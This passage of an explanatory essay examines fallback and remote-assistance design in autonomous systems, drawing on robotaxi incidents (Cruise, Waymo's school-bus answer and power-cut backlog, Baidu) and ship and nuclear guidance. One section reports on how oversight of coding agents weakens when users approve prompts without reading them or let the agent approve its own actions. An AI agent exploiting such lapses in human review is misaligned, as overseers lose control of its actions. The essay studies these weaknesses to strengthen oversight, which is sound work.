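Making every failure visible can also give controllers too many alarms to take seriously. Washington's metro controllers received roughly 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week, but about 100 of the metro's 3,000 or so track circuits produced most of them. Repairing those circuits first would have made the remaining alarms much easier to take seriously. Instead, the metro classed the alarms as minor and let the computer delete them.

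### Do these lessons apply to systems that learn?

Many of these measures control what a component is allowed to do, so they work regardless of what is inside it. An enabling switch stops a robot with a fixed program and a robot with a neural network equally well, provided that it cuts power to the motors rather than just sending the network a request. Restart rules and bypass logs also work for both kinds of robot.

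A learned component's failures are harder to make visible. A ship might use a neural network to look for other vessels in camera images. If salt dried on the lens, the network could report "no vessel ahead" 20 times a second with high confidence, while its heartbeat stayed regular and every message was in the correct format. A rule that stops the ship when the signal disappears would not help, because this failure resembles the false signal at Fort Totten more than a power cut.

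Tests of a learned component also prove less than tests of older equipment. When a technician lays a wire across the middle of a track section to test its circuit, the result applies to almost any train. A network that recognises 10,000 ships in test images may still miss one with an unusual hull at dusk. Engineers can't list all the ways a large network might fail. They can miss possible failures in older equipment too, though to a lesser degree. The metro's 1980 study of how trains might collide, for example, did not examine faults inside the track circuits.

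Independent comparison is therefore even more important for learned components. Radar may detect a ship that a camera misses because of salt on its lens. A second network trained on the same images is a much weaker check, since it may miss the same ships. The system also needs a specified response for when two sources disagree. Carrying on with the more confident source would often be a permissive fallback.

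In joint advice published in 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States recommended judging an AI system by its autonomy and how serious its failure would be. An AI system that suggests which pump to inspect next can be wrong fairly often without much harm. If an AI system adjusts the reactor's cooling, a conventional shutdown system can still act on temperature and pressure without using the AI's output. Engineers can then test the shutdown system in the traditional way, although it protects only against the dangers its sensors can detect.

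A ship can't shut down as simply, because it drifts once its engines stop. Automated ships may also have fewer people on board to notice what the instruments don't detect. Lookouts on the Royal Majesty saw the lights and the discoloured water, but the officer ignored them.

No binding international code for autonomous ships is in force yet. Under a timetable from 2025, the International Maritime Organization planned to adopt a voluntary code for cargo ships in May 2026 and gather experience with it. A mandatory code would follow by July 2030 and take effect in January 2032. The organisation's working groups have agreed that every autonomous ship must have a human master, who need not always be on board but must be able to intervene.

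Drafts of the code also require designers to define an *operational envelope*, the conditions in which the ship can operate safely, and *fallback states* for when it can't stay within them. In a fallback state, the ship might hold position or head for open water, depending on where it is. This structure is sound, but it works only if the ship can detect that it has left the envelope. Less than two hours before the Royal Majesty ran aground, its displays wrongly showed it within 200 metres of its route.

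## What can go wrong when the machine stops and asks for help?

A machine that stops can block an ambulance, trap its passengers or cause a rear-end crash. If it asks for help, the answer may come late or be wrong. Stopping is also an action, and its dangers are the strongest objection to restrictive defaults. The building-site robot could wait behind its painted line with almost no risk, but a car that stops in a live motorway lane can kill people, because other drivers don't expect an obstacle there.

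### Two Teslas that stood still

On the evening of 6 October 2025, a Tesla Model 3 was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* reports that a lorry tried to avoid it, clipped its rear and pushed it into a second lorry. The Tesla's driver, a 43-year-old man, died. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes a similar crash in Mesa, Arizona, just after three in the morning on 31 October. Another Model 3 had stopped on a motorway, and a pickup truck hit it from behind and killed the Tesla's driver.

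Electrek matched both crashes to reports Tesla filed with NHTSA. The reports list the cars' speed as zero and the driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". Tesla redacted the description of each crash, the software version, and whether the system was meant to operate on that road. The Florida police said they did not know why the car had stopped, and Tesla did not respond to Gizmodo's request for comment for *Another Tesla on Autopilot Stopped on Freeway, Driver Died*.

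The software may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, a known problem in Teslas. The driver may have fallen ill or stopped the car deliberately. Level 2 systems also often stop the car when the driver ignores their warnings, and that may have happened here, but there is no public evidence of it. The crashes are therefore evidence that stopping in a lane of moving traffic can be fatal, but not that a driver timeout caused either death.

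Stopping can also save a driver. According to the OECD's *Tesla's AI Self-Driving System Prevents Accident After Driver Passes Out* (2026), a Tesla Cybertruck slowed, switched on its hazard lights and pulled over after its driver lost consciousness on a motorway. The account is an AI-generated summary of one event, so it is weak evidence of how reliably the system does this.

Whether a car should stop depends on how dangerous it would be to drive on. Suppose 600 vehicles an hour use a lane, and one driver in 10,000 fails to avoid a stationary car. During a two-minute stop, 20 vehicles approach, so about one stop in 500 ends in a crash. These numbers are invented, but a designer has to compare the risk of stopping with the risk of driving on. Driving on is almost certainly riskier if the car's sensors have failed, but probably not if the software is merely unsure about a shadow on the road.

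### Cruise: a fallback without a precondition

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

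Cruise explained the manoeuvre in a recall report to NHTSA the following month. The software had wrongly classified the crash as a collision at the side of the car, so the car pulled out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct the software. California had already suspended the company's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

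Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions because it clears the lane and protects the passengers. But a fallback that moves the car must first require evidence that nobody is under the car or touching it. If a person was in front of the car before the impact and the sensors no longer detect her, the software must assume that she may be underneath.

In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward J. Markey, the robotaxi company Waymo describes an alert that asks a remote helper to confirm a collision. The car is designed to pull over with or without the confirmation. This keeps a slow response from leaving the car in traffic, but the car must be able to rule out a trapped pedestrian by itself before it moves.

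### What a remote helper does

A driverless car asks for remote assistance when its software can't confidently interpret something, such as an unusual road closure. Waymo (2024) compares this to phoning a friend. The car keeps using its own sensors while it waits, then decides what to do with the answer. Waymo's letter to Markey says that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car resolves most questions before anyone replies.

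The helpers answer requests from a common pool rather than each watching particular cars. This uses their time efficiently, but a helper starts every request without situation awareness and knows only what the screen shows.

Companies give their helpers different powers. May Mobility's helpers can approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes outside its normal rules. Tesla's helpers can drive a robotaxi remotely at up to 10 mph. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, limits its helpers to information and advice. Interiano (2026) says in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if no helper responds, the lorry carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. The letter gives no waiting time or test results for this timeout response.

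*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that none of the seven companies the office questioned would disclose how often helpers assist their vehicles. The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. Markey's office also worries about transmission delays, which averaged roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds one way. Such delays matter a lot when someone is steering a car remotely, but much less when a helper is responding to a stationary car's request. The best-documented failures of remote assistance involve one wrong answer and others that came minutes late.

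### The school bus: a wrong answer

The companies told Markey's office that their vehicles would reject unsafe advice. Software can do this fairly well when a helper suggests a path, because it can check the path for obstacles. Rejecting bad advice is much harder when the helper identifies an object, because the car requests that help when its own classification is uncertain.

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a helper in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and the helper answered "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended, but nobody was hurt.

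Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop, so human drivers on the spot did no better. But the Waymo car had been the first to stop and would have stayed there if nobody had answered its request for help, so asking made the outcome worse.

Markey's office asks whether the helper had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The licence question matters mainly for Waymo's helpers in the Philippines. A delay of a fraction of a second is an unlikely explanation, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove away. The NTSB has not yet determined why the helper answered "No".

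A safer design would account for what each of the helper's answers lets the car do. "Yes" only keeps the car waiting briefly behind a school bus, while a mistaken "No" sends it past children. The car could therefore require a second helper to confirm a "No", or keep waiting as long as its own cameras detect a possible stop arm.

### The San Francisco power cut: late answers

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a helper to confirm that they may proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, while a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

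Waymo (2026) gave the timing in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic signals went dark at about noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 17:00, requests for help rose far above normal, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 17:55.

Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96 percent of these the car eventually drove on by itself. Ordinary congestion caused some of the stops, so the total overstates the effect of the backlog. The SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, not cars.

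The SFCTA also reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered the emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and firefighters could not get past the cars at two fires, including the one at the substation. The city's dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services. The Voice of San Francisco reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, and that a city supervisor contrasted this with the 30 seconds the law requires. At a hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager admitted that the company "did not perform well", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

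According to Waymo's filing, the cars wait until a helper deals with the request, "which usually happens promptly". Under Jaffe and Leveson's criteria, a missing timeout like this is an omission in the specification. Waymo did have a fallback for a lost connection, in which the car looks for a place to pull over. But the company describes a backlog, so that fallback probably never applied.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith had raised this problem before the power cut. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* argues that a car that pauses in an active lane while it waits, in a way that a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3. Its safety then depends on a person answering in time, even though nobody is in the driver's seat. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure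 in the cars. Smith and Koopman can both be right, because Waymo could have suspended the service sooner and the cars could have had a better fallback than waiting.

### How a queue gets out of hand

An invented example shows how quickly a backlog can build up. A robotaxi company has ten helpers who each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day ten requests arrive each minute, so the helpers are busy half the time. If the requests arrive at random, only about one in 28 has to wait.

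The lights then go out across the city, and requests rise to 40 a minute. The helpers still answer 20, so the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes the power returns, and requests fall back to ten a minute.

| Minutes since the power cut began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 minute |
| 5 | 100 | 5 minutes |
| 15 (power returns) | 300 | 15 minutes |
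| 30 | 150 | 7.5 minutes |
| 45 | 0 | None |

The backlog takes twice as long to clear as it took to build, because the helpers have only ten answers a minute to spare. If the company suspended its service after 55 minutes instead, roughly the time Waymo took after its requests surged, 1,100 requests would be waiting in a large enough fleet. A waiting car doesn't usually ask again, so in practice the backlog can't exceed the number of cars, and a fleet of 300 would be at a standstill after 15 minutes.

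The example also leaves out factors that make a real backlog worse. Stationary cars block other cars, which may then ask for help too. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of the power cut. Each question may also take longer to answer as the streets fill up. If the average rises to 60 seconds, the ten helpers can barely keep up with a normal day's questions.

Answering requests in order of arrival is also a poor policy. A car stopped in front of a fire station should get help first, and moving one car at the head of a line may free the five behind it. Smith suspects that sorting requests poorly can cause longer delays than a shortage of helpers alone would.

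### Why average demand is a poor guide

A company that plans its staffing from average demand assumes that its cars run into trouble independently of one another. If 1,000 cars each request help once every 100 minutes on average, at unrelated times, ten helpers seem like plenty, because more than 20 requests would arrive in only about one minute out of 630, and 40 or more would arrive in a single minute only about once in 2.6 million years.

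This calculation fails during a power cut, snowstorm or earthquake, or after a faulty map or bad software update, because hundreds of cars have the same problem at the same time. Independent problems are easier to plan for in a large fleet because they average out, but a shared failure affects more cars.

The cause can also be a fault in the company's own system. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Gioino (2026) reports that some stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. The police reported no injuries, but Wang, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

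Caixin Global (2026) reports that a suspected system failure triggered safety stops. If so, each car may have correctly followed a restrictive default, but together the stopped cars blocked the city. More helpers would have done little good unless they could move the cars. Designers therefore have to ask whether a fallback is safe for one vehicle and what happens if every vehicle uses it at once.

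Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, make a similar argument about automated operations in general. They recommend judging such systems by how they perform when demand surges or several things fail together, and linking each warning signal to a set action and a named person. Their paper is conceptual and does not test these recommendations on a fleet. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. The alert will help most if somebody has the authority to take cars off the road as soon as it sounds.

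### When people stop reading the requests

People also answer requests differently when they get many of them. Suppose a software agent sends an engineer 200 approval requests a day, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. Reading each request properly takes 20 seconds, which adds up to more than an hour a day. An engineer who approves everything without reading saves that hour but approves a dangerous request every five days on average, and the mistake may go unnoticed for months. Approving requests without reading them in this way is often called *approval fatigue*.

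Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 93 percent of its approval prompts. That doesn't prove they are careless, because most of the requests may deserve approval. To measure carelessness, researchers would have to plant requests that users should refuse and count how many they approve.

There is better evidence that people switch the prompts off. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20 percent of sessions, and the most experienced users do so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Many of them seem to have moved from approving each action to vetoing the ones they object to, which resembles the step from level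 5 to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. This works while they are watching, but the agent keeps acting when they are away.

The comparison doesn't follow a random sample of users over time, and people who keep using a coding agent for hundreds of sessions probably trusted it more to begin with. It is still a warning to designers that if a restrictive default interrupts people too often, they may replace it with a permissive setting, which leaves the system less safe than it would have been with fewer prompts.

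One remedy is to limit what the agent can damage so that it has less to ask about. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that confining the agent to certain files and network connections cut prompts by 84 percent in the company's own use. In the example above, the engineer would receive 32 requests a day instead of 200 and could read them all in about 11 minutes. The 84 percent figure doesn't measure whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

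Remote helpers for cars face similar pressure, especially during a power cut, when they may see hundreds of nearly identical junctions. Aurora's helpers work 12-hour shifts, with breaks away from the desk and training in managing fatigue. Outsiders can't calculate how often helpers make mistakes, because the companies don't disclose how many requests the helpers answer.

### Fallbacks in several steps

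The main reply to the objection is that a restrictive default doesn't have to mean an immediate stop. It can be a *graded fallback*, a series of responses that each have a condition, where the car uses the first one whose condition holds. The table shows an invented example for a robotaxi that has asked a question and received no answer within ten seconds.

| Response, in order of preference | Condition |
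|---|---|
| Take another route at reduced speed | The sensors and brakes work, and the route avoids the problem |
| Park in a legal space nearby | The car can reach the space without an answer |
| Pull over to the kerb or hard shoulder | There is a safe gap to move across |
| Stop in the lane, switch on the hazard lights, and alert the company and the emergency services | None |

Every response that moves the car also requires evidence that nobody is under it or touching it. The last row has no condition, so the car always has a specified response, and it would go straight to that row after a collision like Cruise's. No row allows the action for which the car requested permission.

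Aurora and Waymo both describe fallbacks of this general kind, but their letters to Markey describe the designs without giving test data. The power cut is evidence that the steps have to cover a late answer as well as a lost connection.

A car that slows down before stopping gives traffic behind it more time to react. A lorry travelling at 65 mph reaches a stationary car 150 metres ahead in about five seconds. If the car is still moving at 40 mph, the lorry takes more than 13 seconds to reach it, and its driver needs to slow by only 25 mph to avoid a crash. Regulation 157 already permits a car to slow down while it waits for its driver. The case for slowing first doesn't hold for a car that can no longer detect the road ahead, because it may hit something even at low speed.

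A company can approve a few protective actions in advance so that the car doesn't need an answer in an emergency. Waymo can now mark a region as having a power cut, which gives its cars more context at dark traffic signals, so they send fewer requests for help. The cars crossed dark signals 7,000 times in December, which suggests that they can usually manage such junctions, but the figure doesn't show how many of those crossings a helper approved.

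A mistake is also more serious when one setting covers a whole region, because it could release hundreds of cars, while the wrong answer in Austin released one. Two people should have to approve such a setting, and it should expire after an hour or so unless they renew it.

Cars that ask for help less often may also go where they shouldn't. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a motorway on 5 November 2026. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its motorways on 11 November. Nothing links these events to the changes Waymo made after the power cut, but they show why a company has to count wrongful entries as well as unnecessary stops. Otherwise, it could improve its results just by making its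 cars less cautious.

**Better stopping places.** Maps could mark tunnels, overpasses and fire-station exits as places to avoid, and a car with a developing problem could stop before it reaches one. Waymo also has a tool that lets a helper prompt a stopped car to move onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. These ideas are plausible, but nobody has published measurements of how many crashes or blockages they prevent.

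Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 helpers on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Koopman has called for extra permits once a fleet passes a certain size. A regulator could limit the number of vehicles per helper based on how many might ask for help at once, rather than on average demand.

At 30 seconds per answer, one helper can answer four simultaneous requests within two minutes. If all 829 cars that passed through San Francisco's power cut had asked at once, Waymo would have needed 208 helpers to answer them within that time, about three times as many as it had on duty worldwide two months later. Most of those helpers would be idle on an ordinary day. Building cars that can get out of the way without an answer would probably be cheaper than employing that many people, and safer if the phone network also failed.
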